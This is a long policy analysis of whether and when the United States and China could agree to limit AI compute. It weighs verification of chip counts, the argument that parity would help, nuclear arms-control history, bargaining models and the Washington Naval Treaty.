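Tighter controls on chipmaking tools would probably delay Chinese self-sufficiency and so leave more time to negotiate an agreement. But each new control also leaves less to offer China in return for signing, and less to withhold if it later breaks the agreement.

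### Would haste produce a weak agreement?

Most of the technology for checking an agreement is not ready. Scher and Thiergart say that the vast majority of the methods they studied need years of research and development. One of the more promising is a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip and checks its work. Engineers could probably design and test a version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips.

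Even with access to a data center, inspectors may find it hard to tell prohibited training from other work. Developers might also split a large training run across several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each, so inspectors would have to monitor fairly small sites. Negotiators in a hurry could easily agree on a limit that nobody knows how to check.

Supporters of an early agreement can reply that simple methods would work now if governments allowed enough access. Inspectors could visit data centers, count chips and install cameras. They could also restrict the connections between groups of chips. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast links to one another but only a slow link to the outside, fast enough to send answers to users but too slow to split a training run across groups. MIRI's treaty comes with a plan for introducing it in stages.

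Governments can also prepare for a limit before they agree on one. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. IFP recommends using the existing US–China dialogue to prepare verification measures.

Two years of development would end around the start of 2029, when China would probably still need foreign tools. The two governments could start counting chips now and settle the limits later. But access is hard to get, because both would have to let foreign inspectors into their best data centers. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that a pact does not require trust, but that each side needs enough confidence that the other is also constrained. An agreement without inspections would not provide that confidence.

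### Would pressure drive production underground?

A threatened government has good reasons to make its chips at home and conceal how many it has. But Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a covert plant could not make frontier AI chips today, because the plants that make them are too large and complex to keep secret, and they expect this to remain true in the coming years.

China could more easily understate the output of known factories. A factory could report a lower yield than it had and divert the extra chips. If China hid a tenth of the chips Huawei is expected to make with Chinese memory in 2028, it would have enough for a 100-day run of 5×10^26 operations. Inspectors with access could compare the numbers of logic dies, memory stacks and finished chips, so China would have to falsify several sets of records consistently.

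Huawei already does not disclose who makes its HBM, and more pressure would probably make Chinese companies disclose even less. This is a good argument against threats without an offer, but it doesn't favor waiting, because uncounted chips would accumulate in the meantime.

### Would an early limit lock in the American lead?

China's commerce ministry criticized Amodei's September plan, and Stan reports that Beijing called it a Cold War script. Proposals to count chips can arouse the same suspicion. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces American export controls partly to "compute governance", the idea that governments can control AI by controlling chips. Chinese officials could reasonably see chip inspections as another use of that idea.

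Hostile language may make an agreement harder to reach. *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a letter in The Straits Times from a freelance policy adviser, calls it unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after labeling it "authoritarian" and a "grave danger". The letter cites a study in which negative descriptions of adversaries made the public less willing to cooperate against common threats, but admits that political leaders may react differently. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how China would respond if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants.

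Whether a limit locks in the American lead depends on what it covers:

- A freeze on total compute at the end of 2026 would leave the United States about 12 times as much as China, with roughly 35 million H100e against 3 million.
- An equal ceiling of 10 million H100e would require the United States to give up about 25 million, while China could more than triple its stock.
- An equal limit on training runs would take away much of the benefit of having more chips for training, but the United States could still run many more copies of the permitted models.

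MIRI's treaty applies the same training limits to both countries and gives them the first seats on its governing council. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it would cede the American lead in AI technology. These terms answer much of the objection from China's side, but they make it harder to win support for the treaty in Washington, where Trump has resisted curbs on AI.

Amodei's approach would be easier for Washington to accept, because it would keep both the export controls and the US lead. For the same reason, it gives Beijing little incentive to agree to limits. The United States would probably have to offer more, such as relief from some controls, or convince Beijing that unrestrained AI development is dangerous enough to justify limits even for the country that is behind.

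## What is the case that parity would make agreement easier?

Parity would make a limit on AI compute easier to state and for both governments to defend at home. It could also make cheating more dangerous, because a small secret advance might put either country ahead. People who expect parity to help rely mostly on an analogy with nuclear arms control, but that history only partly supports them. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to a test ban in 1963, when the American arsenal was about seven times as large as the Soviet one. They agreed to limit missiles in 1972, when they were near parity, but by then they also had satellites that could count the missiles.

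### Why equality might help

If each country had about 10 million H100e, a ceiling of 10 million would limit both equally, and neither leader would have to explain at home why their country had accepted second place. Today, only the United States would have to give up chips under such a ceiling.

Parity would also make the two countries more equally able to retaliate. If the United States broke an agreement now, China would have about a twelfth as much compute to respond with, so it has reason to want stronger guarantees than the United States does. Near parity, either country could respond to a violation by resuming its own development.

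Parity might also make the leader more willing to agree to limits. In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser gets shot. If one runner starts half a mile from the finish and the other starts at the starting line, the one ahead should probably run. If both start at the starting line, they should agree to cancel the race.

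Some simple arithmetic shows how this works. Suppose winning the AI race is worth 1 to a country, losing costs it L, and a truce is worth 0. If its chance of winning is p, racing beats a truce when:

p − (1 − p) × L > 0, or p > L ÷ (1 + L)

If losing is three times as bad as winning is good, a country should race only if its chance of winning is above 75%. At parity, neither country's chance is that high, so both prefer a truce. If one country has a 90% chance, it prefers to race, while the other still prefers a truce. Parity would therefore make agreement easier by changing the leader's preference.

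This reasoning leaves out the danger that a race poses to both countries. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, a 2026 paper, points out that no state has an interest in its rivals losing control of superintelligent AI. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is so harmful that limits make sense even for purely self-interested states. Suppose the race might end in a catastrophe that is as bad for each country as losing. In the example above, a leader with a 90% chance of winning if no catastrophe occurred would still prefer a truce if it put the risk of catastrophe above about 17%. Greater fear of AI could therefore have the same effect as parity, at any ratio of compute.

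### Who argues this about AI?

Goldstein, a philosopher, and Salib, a law professor, make the clearest case that near-equality in AI favors a truce. They wrote after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that matched recent American ones, although they doubted that China had really caught up. Their argument is about the capability of each country's models rather than its compute. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, put China eight months behind in AI in 2026, when the US had about 10 times as much compute. If leaders judge the race by the capability of the models, the argument may already apply, and parity in compute would do less to make a truce easier.

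Goldstein and Salib do not recommend waiting for parity, either, as their later call to threaten China with throttling shows.

Among Chinese scholars, the political scientist Zheng Yongnian comes closest to making the parity argument, in a 2024 interview that appears in Geopolitechs' *Zheng Yongnian*. He says the United States and the Soviet Union were forced to negotiate because each had built enough nuclear weapons to destroy the other. But this argument rests on mutual vulnerability, which does not require equal numbers of weapons. Zheng also hopes that AI talks will not become a new version of the nuclear talks, because AI is part of daily life and spreads easily.

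Other Chinese experts put more weight on shared risks and equal treatment. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarizes several views from May 2026. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wants reciprocity and says China would not accept risk frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US". Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University calls a sweeping framework unrealistic and prefers narrow work on risks that both countries clearly share. None of the experts it cites makes parity a condition. Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (September 2026) again argues for practical cooperation alongside competition.

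China's nuclear diplomacy is better evidence that it dislikes negotiating from a weaker position. In 2020 it refused to join arms control talks with the United States and Russia, whose arsenals were many times larger. Fu Cong, then its chief arms control official, said that China would gladly take part if the United States cut its arsenal to China's level.

The recent AI talks are evidence against the idea that parity makes agreement easier. The first official dialogue, in 2024, achieved little. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, thought the prospects were much better two years later because both countries now took extreme risks seriously. Shanghai AI Lab, for example, had developed its own tests for them. The American lead in compute probably grew over the same period, so parity cannot explain the new dialogue. But talking is much easier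 than accepting limits, and Singer considers a grand bargain neither realistic nor desirable.

### What the nuclear cases support

The table gives rounded estimates of each country's whole nuclear stockpile.

| Proposal or agreement | US warheads | Soviet warheads | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | About 9 | None | No agreement |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | About 28,000 | About 4,000 | Signed |
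| SALT I, 1972 | About 27,000 | About 14,000 | Signed |

The Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control, fits the parity argument best. Bernard Baruch, the American representative, presented it to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on June 14, 1946 (Williams 2005). According to *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, the Soviet Union would have had to accept intrusive inspections in return for a promise that the United States would later give up its bombs. Moscow demanded a rewrite, and the haggling lasted until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

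The Soviet Union had good reason to reject a deal that would have stopped its nuclear program while the American weapons still existed. But it was also a closed country with much to hide, and it might have refused inspectors even if it had had its own bombs. Even after the American monopoly ended, it took 14 years to reach the first treaty limiting nuclear testing.

**The Partial Test Ban Treaty** shows that rivals can reach an agreement when they are far from equal. McGuire credits the agreement to the Cuban Missile Crisis, which had frightened both governments nine months earlier. But the treaty banned only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each country could detect from outside the other's territory. It allowed underground tests, which were harder to detect without inspections, and both countries carried out most of their nuclear tests after signing. It also did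 not limit how many weapons either side could hold, so it is weak evidence about whether unequal rivals would accept a cap on compute.

The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced limits on weapons. ChinaTalk's *Cold War Lessons for AI Dialogue* argues that real negotiation began only when the Soviet Union approached parity. In 1967, Premier Alexei Kosygin angrily rejected an American request to give up missile defenses. Five years later, the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which allowed both countries the same small number of missile defenses.

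A second agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles at about 1,700 for the United States and 2,350 for the Soviet Union. The United States had more warheads and bombers, but its lower launcher limit looked like inferiority, and Congress asked that future treaties not set lower limits for the United States. Congress's reaction is good evidence that equal limits are easier to defend at home. Equal limits are not always enough, though. SALT II set equal ceilings in 1979, and the US Senate never ratified it.

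SALT I also failed to stop the growth in warheads. It counted launchers, so both countries put several warheads on each missile, as many as ten on the largest Soviet ones. The Soviet stockpile grew from about 14,000 warheads in 1972 to about 40,000 in 1986, though many were short-range weapons that the agreement did not cover. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) finds that successful agreements have served several purposes at once, including the pursuit of advantage. An equal cap on H100e would probably push competition toward better algorithms and memory, much as SALT I pushed it toward more warheads per missile.

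Better monitoring, rather than parity, may explain SALT I. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) compares SALT I with similar talks on a freeze that failed in 1964, and credits the later success to satellites, which let each country count the other's missile silos without inspectors. But the Soviet arsenal grew quickly over the same years, so parity and better monitoring arrived together and the comparison cannot separate their effects.

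The talks on intermediate-range missiles are a somewhat better test. They failed between 1980 and 1983 and succeeded in 1987, though the overall nuclear balance was near parity both times. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to inspections. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, but decided these would expose too many of its own secrets. It later proposed a sensor at a single production plant. The sensor could recognize banned missiles leaving the plant without revealing the design of permitted ones. The comparison is imperfect because the United States deployed its own intermediate-range missiles in Europe from late 1983 and so had more to trade. But it shows that overall parity was not sufficient for an agreement.

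### Where chips differ from missiles

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 military technologies by how easily an observer can distinguish their military uses from civilian ones, and how widely armed forces and the economy use them. Long-range missiles suit arms control because they are easy to recognize and have few uses. Drones and cyber weapons are hard to tell apart from civilian technology and are widely used, which puts them in what Vaynman and Volpe call a "dead zone" for arms control.

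The use of an AI chip falls in or near this dead zone, since the same chip can be used to recommend videos or plan a military operation. The chip itself is easier to deal with because an inspector can tell an accelerator from an ordinary processor, and only a few plants make accelerators. A cap on the number of chips is therefore closer to SALT I than a limit on training would be.

Chips are still much easier to hide than silos. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts of power, as much as 5,500 American homes use. Missiles also last for decades, while the world's stock of AI chips has roughly doubled or tripled each year, so a count showing parity in January could be badly out of date by December.

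Nuclear parity was stable partly because, once each country could destroy the other, more warheads added little. Nobody knows of a point beyond which more compute would add similarly little. Even lasting equality in AI might not bring stability. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses caps meant to keep any state from getting too far ahead, but warns that even fully equal AI capabilities would not rule out destabilizing shifts in power.

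### Coe and Vaynman's model

An arms race is expensive for both sides, so rivals should usually prefer a deal that gets them the same outcome for less. Coe and Vaynman use a model of two states, one that might arm and one that watches it, to explain why rivals rarely make such deals.

In each period, the first state can pay a cost k to arm in secret, with a probability λ of success. If it does not succeed, the other state detects the attempt with probability τ. Let S be the benefit of the deal to the two states together, which the watching state can use to reward compliance. Let G be what the first state would gain from its new weapons, compared with what it gets if the deal collapses. Leaving out the discount for future payoffs, a deal can deter cheating if:

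[λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

The left side is the chance that cheating is detected, multiplied by the reward at stake. The right side is the expected gain from cheating, minus its cost. Suppose λ is 10%, k is 1, S is 10 and G is 50. The monitoring state must then detect at least 33% of attempts. If G doubles to 100, it must detect at least 89%.

Detecting cheating more reliably usually requires giving inspectors more access, which may also reveal weaknesses in the inspected state's defenses. The inspecting state might then be tempted to abandon the deal and exploit them. This limits how much inspection a state can safely accept, and a deal is possible only if deterring cheating takes less than that limit. If satellites, spies and public records are enough to deter cheating, this problem does not arise.

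Iraq shows how the two requirements can conflict. It had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, partly because it feared they would help the United States overthrow Saddam Hussein. Inspections may be more dangerous for a weak state facing a much stronger one, which supports the case for parity. But the United States was trying to remove the Iraqi government, and that hostility probably mattered more than the imbalance of power.

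Coe and Vaynman's model does not include parity among its conditions for a deal. They find that a deal is possible, however strong the temptation to cheat, if inspections reveal nothing that the other side can exploit.

### What two separate supply chains would change

Self-sufficiency and parity would affect the two requirements differently:

| Change | Detecting violations | Keeping inspections safe |
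|---|---|---|
| China becomes self-sufficient | Harder from outside China | Probably easier for China |
| The two countries reach parity | More important, since small violations matter more | Somewhat easier for the weaker side |

Once China was self-sufficient, foreign suppliers' records would no longer help outsiders estimate its output. CSIS expects China to hide its manufacturing capacity and yields, so the United States would need more access to Chinese factories. China would need less access to American ones because it can learn a lot from what American companies publish. Coe and Vaynman also expect open societies to be easier to monitor from outside. China might see this unequal access as unfair even if the limits were equal.

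Self-sufficiency should make inspections safer for China. An inspector in one of SMIC's factories today would see which machines and spare parts come from abroad, and that information would help guide the next round of export controls. Britain similarly opposed military inspections in the early 1930s because its Admiralty feared they would reveal how low its stocks had fallen. Once China no longer needed foreign parts, it would have less to fear from inspections, though it would still want to protect its manufacturing methods.

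Inspectors could catch diversion by comparing a factory's counts of logic dies, memory stacks and finished chips, but they would also learn its yields, which are among the secrets China most wants to keep. Counting only the finished chips leaving a packaging plant, an approach much like the missile sensor, would reveal less but would miss chips that China packaged elsewhere.

A neutral inspectorate could make the full comparison and report only whether China had complied. Both countries would have to trust it, and the UN inspection teams in Iraq are a bad precedent because American intelligence reportedly penetrated them.

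### Could near-equality sharpen the race?

Anthropic's warning about rushed releases in a close race also counts against parity. Goldstein and Salib consider a related objection, that AI competition may have "momentum", with each step ahead worth more than the last. They reply that small gains are worth least when the rivals are nearly tied, because the other side can match them. This reply is only partly convincing, because if a large lead is very valuable, each country also has reason to fear that the other will gain one first.

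In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models this fear for an agreement to pause frontier AI. The agreement can last as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than each country gains from cooperating. The less time a country has to respond to a secret advance, the more monitoring it needs. With Gan's illustrative numbers, the agreement can last only if each country has at least 6.9 months to respond.

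| Relationship between the countries | Response time at the start, months | Last month an agreement is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Follower has less compute and is six months behind | 12 | 18.9 |
| Follower has equal compute and is six months behind | 4.4 | Never |
| Equal in both, and a 6-month lead is decisive | 6 | Never |
| Equal in both, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12 | 12.4 |
| Equal in both, and an 18-month lead is decisive | 18 | 22.8 |

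In the first case, the follower needs 12 months to close a six-month gap because most of its progress comes from the leader's ideas, which help less as it catches up. A follower with equal compute relies on its own research and needs only 4.4 months, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Halving the cost of monitoring would make an agreement possible even with equal compute.

The last row supports the case for parity. If only a very long lead would be decisive, an equal pair can sustain a pause longer than the unequal pair in the first row. Gan also finds that a deal is harder to reach if the leader expects to win more than half of the control in a contested race, because the follower then gains less from cooperating.

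Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months during the pause, which steadily shortens the response time. A compute agreement would aim to prevent this growth. But even with no growth in compute, Gan's equations imply that a follower with equal compute would catch up in about five months, too quickly for an agreement at the original cost of monitoring. These numbers come from a hypothetical scenario and should not be used to set a date for negotiations, but they show that parity in compute can make an agreement harder to keep, even if it helps the two sides reach one.

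### Agreement without parity

Waiting for parity could take a long time. The American lead in 2030 will probably be between 5 to 1 and 20 to 1, and China may never catch up. The two governments might also disagree about when they had reached parity, since a Chinese state institute already puts China ahead.

The expectation of a narrower gap might be enough to make the leading country negotiate, because it has more to offer before its advantage shrinks. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, urged Trump to seek an AI deal with China and noted that China had spent a decade investing in its own chip supply chain.

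McGuire wants the United States to widen the gap instead. He argues that if China saw a large and growing American lead as a serious threat, it would welcome a deal that put even modest constraints on American AI, and would comply for fear of being caught cheating. McGuire thinks tighter export controls could extend the lead from eight months to 18 or 24.

Fear would plausibly make China want limits on the United States, but it is less clear that China would accept limits on itself. McGuire notes that Chinese military strategists see arms control as a way for great powers to protect their advantages, and a larger American lead would seem to confirm that view. With a comfortable lead, the United States would also have less reason to restrain itself.

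In one of their hypothetical futures, Scher and Thiergart imagine a different deal between very unequal countries. The United States has about 80% of the world's AI chips, and an American company works with the US government to build AI that can do almost all remote work. China fears that the system will be used to develop AI far beyond human ability, and it threatens war unless the United States slows down. To avoid a possible nuclear war, the two governments agree to let China check that American development is moving slowly. Most of the monitoring applies to the United States, because China has so little compute. China might also get access to older American models or a share of the economic gains.

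*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) explains why a rival might be so afraid. Some analysts think that if only one country had very powerful AI, that country could undermine nuclear deterrence and gain a lasting advantage over all others. The paper calls such abilities speculative, but foreign governments might worry about them anyway.

This kind of deal would put inspectors where most of the chips are, and it closely matches Coe and Vaynman's model, in which one state might arm and the other monitors it. But the United States would have to believe China's threat and then open its most valuable data centers to Chinese inspection. If American developers stopped near 5×10^26 operations per training run, the United States would soon want inspectors in China too, because China already has more than enough chips for a run of that size.

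## Would an early agreement survive a change in the balance?

An agreement that fixed each country's share of AI compute would probably not last if China's chip production grew fast, because China could soon get more by leaving. Equal limits on how both countries use their chips would be more likely to last, since they do not depend on who has more. The closest historical case is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which lasted 13 years. Japan then withdrew, even though the treaty was holding back its stronger rival.

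### The commitment problem

Two states can often find terms that both prefer to a conflict. But if one expects to grow stronger, it will later have a reason to demand better terms, and no court can hold it to the original ones. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) shows that this problem can lead to war even when both states understand each other perfectly.

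In Fearon's model, a rising state and a declining state divide something valuable, such as territory, in each period. The rising state makes a demand, and the declining state accepts or fights. The rising state's chance of winning a war is p₁ now and p₂, which is higher, from the next period on. C is the damage a war would do to the declining state, and δ, between 0 and 1, is the value of a payoff next period as a fraction of its value now.

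Whatever the rising state promises today, it will use its full bargaining power next period. The most it can offer now is everything at stake in the current period. The declining state will attack anyway if:

δ × p₂ − p₁ > C × (1 − δ)²

The declining state fights because it expects a bad peace once its rival is stronger, even if it does not fear a future attack. Fearon's example is 1914, when German leaders worried about Russia's growing army. Russia could have promised not to press Austria in the Balkans, but a stronger Russia would have had an incentive to do so anyway. Fearon thinks this fear made German leaders more willing to risk war, but not that it caused the war by itself.

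Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, finds that the speed of the shift matters as well as its size. If states care enough about the future, bargaining breaks down when:

Δ × (1 − d) > d

Here Δ is how much one state's chance of winning changes in one period, and d is the share of the total value that fighting destroys. If fighting destroys 10%, the change must be larger than about 11 percentage points for a fight to break out. When power shifts more slowly, the states can adjust their bargain a little in each period and avoid a fight.

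The alternative to an agreement on compute is usually a continued race, not a war. If the United States expects China to catch up, it may prefer to use its lead now rather than sign an agreement that China will want to renegotiate in 2030. But the American lead could also grow, as it does in one of Rhodium Group's scenarios, and China would then have reason to doubt American promises.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that commitment problems create a significant risk of a pre-emptive war before one state builds superintelligence. Commitment problems could also cause an agreement to fail without a war.

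### Sign now or wait?

A simple example shows when China would gain by signing early. Suppose an agreement freezes each country's share of their combined compute. China can sign in 2027 and keep its 2027 share, or sign in 2030 at its 2030 share after three more years of racing. Let c be the cost to China of one year of racing, measured in the percentage points of share it would give up to avoid that year. China gains by signing now if:

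c × years of waiting > share in 2030 − share in 2027

The table applies this to Rhodium Group's ratios. The last column shows how much China would have to lose from a year of racing for signing in 2027 to be the better choice.

| US policy and Chinese chipmaking | US lead, 2027 to 2030 | China's share, 2027 to 2030 | Cost needed, points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed remote access, slow growth | 7 to 1, then 5 to 1 | 12.5% to 16.7% | 1.4 |
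| Managed remote access, fast growth | 7 to 1, then 3 to 1 | 12.5% to 25% | 4.2 |
| Strict enforcement, slow growth | 12 to 1, then 17 to 1 | 7.7% to 5.6% | None |
| Strict enforcement, fast growth | 12 to 1, then 5 to 1 | 7.7% to 16.7% | 3.0 |

Under strict enforcement, whether China can gain by waiting depends on the forecast for its chip production. If production grows slowly, China should sign at once, even if racing has no downside for it, because its share of compute is falling. If production grows fast, it should wait unless it sees a considerable downside to racing.

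The cost of racing also matters, and people disagree about it even more than they do about chips. Scher and colleagues report that many experts see around a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction. A Chinese leader who believed this would presumably put c far above 4 points a year and sign under any of the four forecasts. A leader who thought of AI as an ordinary industry might see the race as a good investment with no cost.

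Even if a freeze at today's shares fails, another division might work. Each country should be willing to give up some of the share it expects in 2030 to avoid racing until then. Suppose each would give up 2 percentage points to avoid a year of racing, or 6 points over three years. If both expect China to reach 25%, China would want at least 19% and the United States would concede up to 31%. They could settle on 22%, but not on 12.5%.

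This works less well if the two governments believe different forecasts. Suppose that, under strict enforcement, China expects its share to reach 16.7%, while the United States expects China's share to fall to 5.6%. China would then want at least 10.7%, and the United States would concede at most 11.6%, leaving less than 1 point of room for a deal. If each country would give up only 1 point for each year of racing avoided, China would want at least 13.7% and the United States would concede at most 8.6%, so no share would satisfy both.

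Such a disagreement is plausible, since outside forecasts of Huawei's production have often been wrong and Chinese officials can see factory yields that foreigners have to guess. Sharing that information might be hard. Fearon describes a similar problem before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while Japan's army chief put his side's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan could not correct the Russians, because they would have had no reason to believe its claims, and revealing its war plan would have made the plan less likely to work. China could open its memory plants to prove they were doing well, but that would also show Washington which tools to restrict next.

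The example leaves out several things that could change the answer:

- It assumes that China would keep to its 2027 share after signing. By 2030 China might be able to build far more than that share allows, which is the commitment problem again.
- American policy partly determines the starting point. Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement would double the American lead in 2027 from 6 to 1 to 12 to 1, which would cut the share China could freeze from 14.3% to 7.7%.
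- A larger share in 2030 might come too late. Rhodium Group thinks that AI able to build its own successors without human help may be getting close, and that nobody knows whether it would give the leader a decisive advantage. If it did so before 2030, China would gain little by waiting.
- Shares of compute are a rough measure of power. They ignore the quality of each country's models and chips.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

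After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building battleships faster than they could comfortably afford. In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed that they stop building them for ten years, scrap the unfinished ones and accept a ratio of 5:5:3. The three countries, together with France and Italy, signed a treaty along these lines in February 1922. The treaty text, printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), allowed the United States and Britain to replace up to 525,000 tons each of capital ships (battleships and other large gun-armed warships), and Japan up to 315,000 tons.

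Japan's navy strongly disliked the ratio. Its planners assumed that an American fleet crossing the Pacific would need to be 50% stronger than the defending fleet, so they wanted at least 70% of American strength. Japan was already close to that. Its delegation put the existing strengths of Britain, the United States and Japan at 147, 100 and 70.5, according to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online.

Kato Tomosaburo, the navy minister who led the delegation, accepted 60% anyway. As Asada recounts in *The Washington Conference* (1994), Kato had told a parliamentary committee in 1919 that if Japan tried to compete with the United States, "we are simply not up to it." Japan was in a recession and could not afford its own building plan. In the terms of the example above, Kato expected Japan's share to fall if it waited, so signing for less than its current share made sense.

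In return, Kato got an agreement that the three powers would not strengthen their bases on many Pacific islands, including the Philippines and Guam. He considered this more important than the exact ratio. Without better bases there, the United States would struggle to fight near Japan. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* argues that the trade gave Japan naval dominance in the western Pacific. Hughes gave up little, because he expected Congress to refuse to pay for the bases anyway.

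The United States had the most room to grow, but it agreed to limit its strength. In Fearon's model, a rising state can benefit from giving up some future power if that keeps others from acting against it. The concession was also believable, because battleships and fortified harbors take years to build and are hard to hide.

The agreement had much weaker support inside Japan. Vice-Admiral Kato Kanji, the delegation's chief naval expert, called it an unequal treaty and sent objections to Tokyo behind the minister's back. Kato Tomosaburo hoped to put civilians in charge of the navy ministry and bring the naval staff under its control, but he died in August 1923 before doing either. In February of that year, Japan had adopted a defense policy that described a clash with the United States as inevitable. Asada attributes much of this policy to Kato Kanji, by then vice chief of the naval staff.

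A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, covered cruisers, destroyers and submarines, whose numbers the Washington treaty had left unlimited. Japan got about 70% of American tonnage across these types, close to the ratio its navy had long wanted, but only 60% in heavy cruisers. The revolt continued. Kato Kanji, now chief of the naval staff, tried to get the Emperor to block the treaty, according to Japan's National Diet Library.

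In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty. *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* explains that Japan wanted to end the ratio system. In a statement reported in a newspaper in Papers Past, Japan's Foreign Office argued that unequal treaties no longer kept the country safe because warships, aircraft and other weapons had developed rapidly, and it asked for a common upper limit. *Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull* (1934) replied that countries should have equal security, which did not require equal armaments because their defensive needs differed.

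The treaty ended in December 1936. The table shows how Japan's position changed. The first two rows give the naval strengths discussed in Washington and the limit on capital ships. The later rows cover whole fleets and use Japanese naval estimates from *Estimate of the Situation Prior to Outbreak of War*, an account of Japan's war planning.

| Date | Japanese strength as a share of American strength |
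|---|---|
| 1921, Japan's own count | 70.5% |
| 1922, treaty limit | 60% |
| Late 1941, estimate | 70–75% |
| 1943, forecast | About 50% |
| 1944, forecast | 30% or less |

Fatton (2017) argues in *Institutional Dynamics, Civil-Military Relations and Japan’s 1936 Withdrawal from the Washington System* that leaving was strategically rational for the navy. The 1941 figure partly supports this, because Japan briefly had the strength its planners wanted. But Kato Tomosaburo had been right that Japan would fall behind in a long race. By the end of 1941 the United States had more than 1.9 million tons of warships under construction or planned, and Japan had less than 320,000.

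Japan was now the declining side, and its leaders reasoned much as Fearon's model predicts. In November 1941 the army's chief of staff argued that each day of delay put Japan at a greater disadvantage, partly because it could not keep up in an arms race. Japan attacked a month later. The end of naval limits was only one cause, along with Japan's war in China and its need for oil.

The comparison with compute is loose. A fleet 60% the size of America's could be enough for Japan near its own coast, because distance protected it. China has around a tenth of American compute, and distance doesn't make up for that. The naval balance also changed slowly enough for a fixed ratio to last into the 1930s, whereas China's compute stock more than quadruples between the end of 2028 and the end of 2030 in the fast case of the earlier projection.

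### Terms that could bend

An agreement could schedule China's share of compute to rise from 12.5% in 2027 to 25% in 2030, by about 4 points a year. China would get what it hoped to gain by waiting, and both countries would avoid three years of racing. A deal would also survive yearly steps more easily than a single jump to 25%. If each country's share of compute is taken as its chance of winning in Powell's condition, a deal would survive the single jump only if racing would destroy at least 11% of the total value. With yearly steps, the threshold would be 4%.

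But a schedule works only if both governments believe roughly the same forecast. In Rhodium Group's scenario with managed remote access, China would have reached only 16.7% by 2030 if its chipmaking grew slowly. The United States would then have conceded about 8 percentage points too many and might want to leave the agreement.

The agreement could tie the shares to China's measured production instead, but China could then get a larger share by building more factories. Japan's naval staff responded to a similar incentive in the 1920s. It expected another conference on naval limits and, as Asada describes, urged faster shipbuilding so that Japan would negotiate from a stronger position.

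China could make its promise more believable by limiting the number of chip plants or lithography machines it has, much as the United States gave up fortifying its island bases. Large plants take years to build and are hard to hide. The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would track new chips from production onward, which would help inspectors check such a limit.

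China would want something equally hard to reverse in return. A promise to relax export controls is weak because Washington can go back on it, as it has shown several times since 2022. Delivered chips and chipmaking tools are much harder to take back, but the tools would increase what China could demand later. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few small islands partly because it feared Stalin would use them to demand more.

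In Powell's analysis, gradual concessions of this kind need not cause a breakdown, but a concession that suddenly changes the balance can. Yearly deliveries of finished chips would therefore be a safer concession than extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which could greatly raise the quality of the chips China makes.

**Equal limits on use.** A cap on the computation either country may use in one training run would be the same for both, whether the American lead is 12 to 1 or 3 to 1. The Washington treaty had rules of this kind alongside its ratios. No country's capital ships could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. In 1934 Japan objected to the ratios and asked for a common limit instead.

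Limits on use become outdated as better algorithms let developers do more with the same amount of computation. To prevent this, the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted at MIRI would restrict research on better algorithms. Inspectors would check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers, which would be much harder than counting chips. The treaty would also let the parties change the training limits after it takes effect, and would keep the governing council small so that changes need few signatures.

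The Washington treaty required a conference after eight years to consider new technology, and any member could ask for one sooner if its security had changed. No member could leave before the end of 1936, and leaving required two years' notice. All members had to meet within a year of that notice. Hull hoped the two years would allow time for a new agreement, but the members reached none that kept Japan in the system.

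Eight years between reviews would be far too long for compute, and a review every year or two seems more realistic. Two years' notice of withdrawal would be more useful under a cap on total holdings than under a limit on training, because a country needs time to build tens of millions of chips and its rival could use that time to respond. But with the chips it already has, China would need only months to exceed the training limits discussed earlier, far less than the notice period. Notice also helps only against a country that leaves openly, since one that meant to cheat would not give any.

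### After Western supplies stop mattering

Self-sufficiency in chips would affect these terms differently from a move toward parity. If China made all its own chips but still trailed the US by 10 to 1 in compute, it might still accept a fixed share, but foreign suppliers could no longer help enforce that share.

| Term | If China's share grows | If China no longer needs foreign supplies |
|---|---|---|
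| Fixed shares | China has a growing reason to leave | Needs inspectors in Chinese chip plants |
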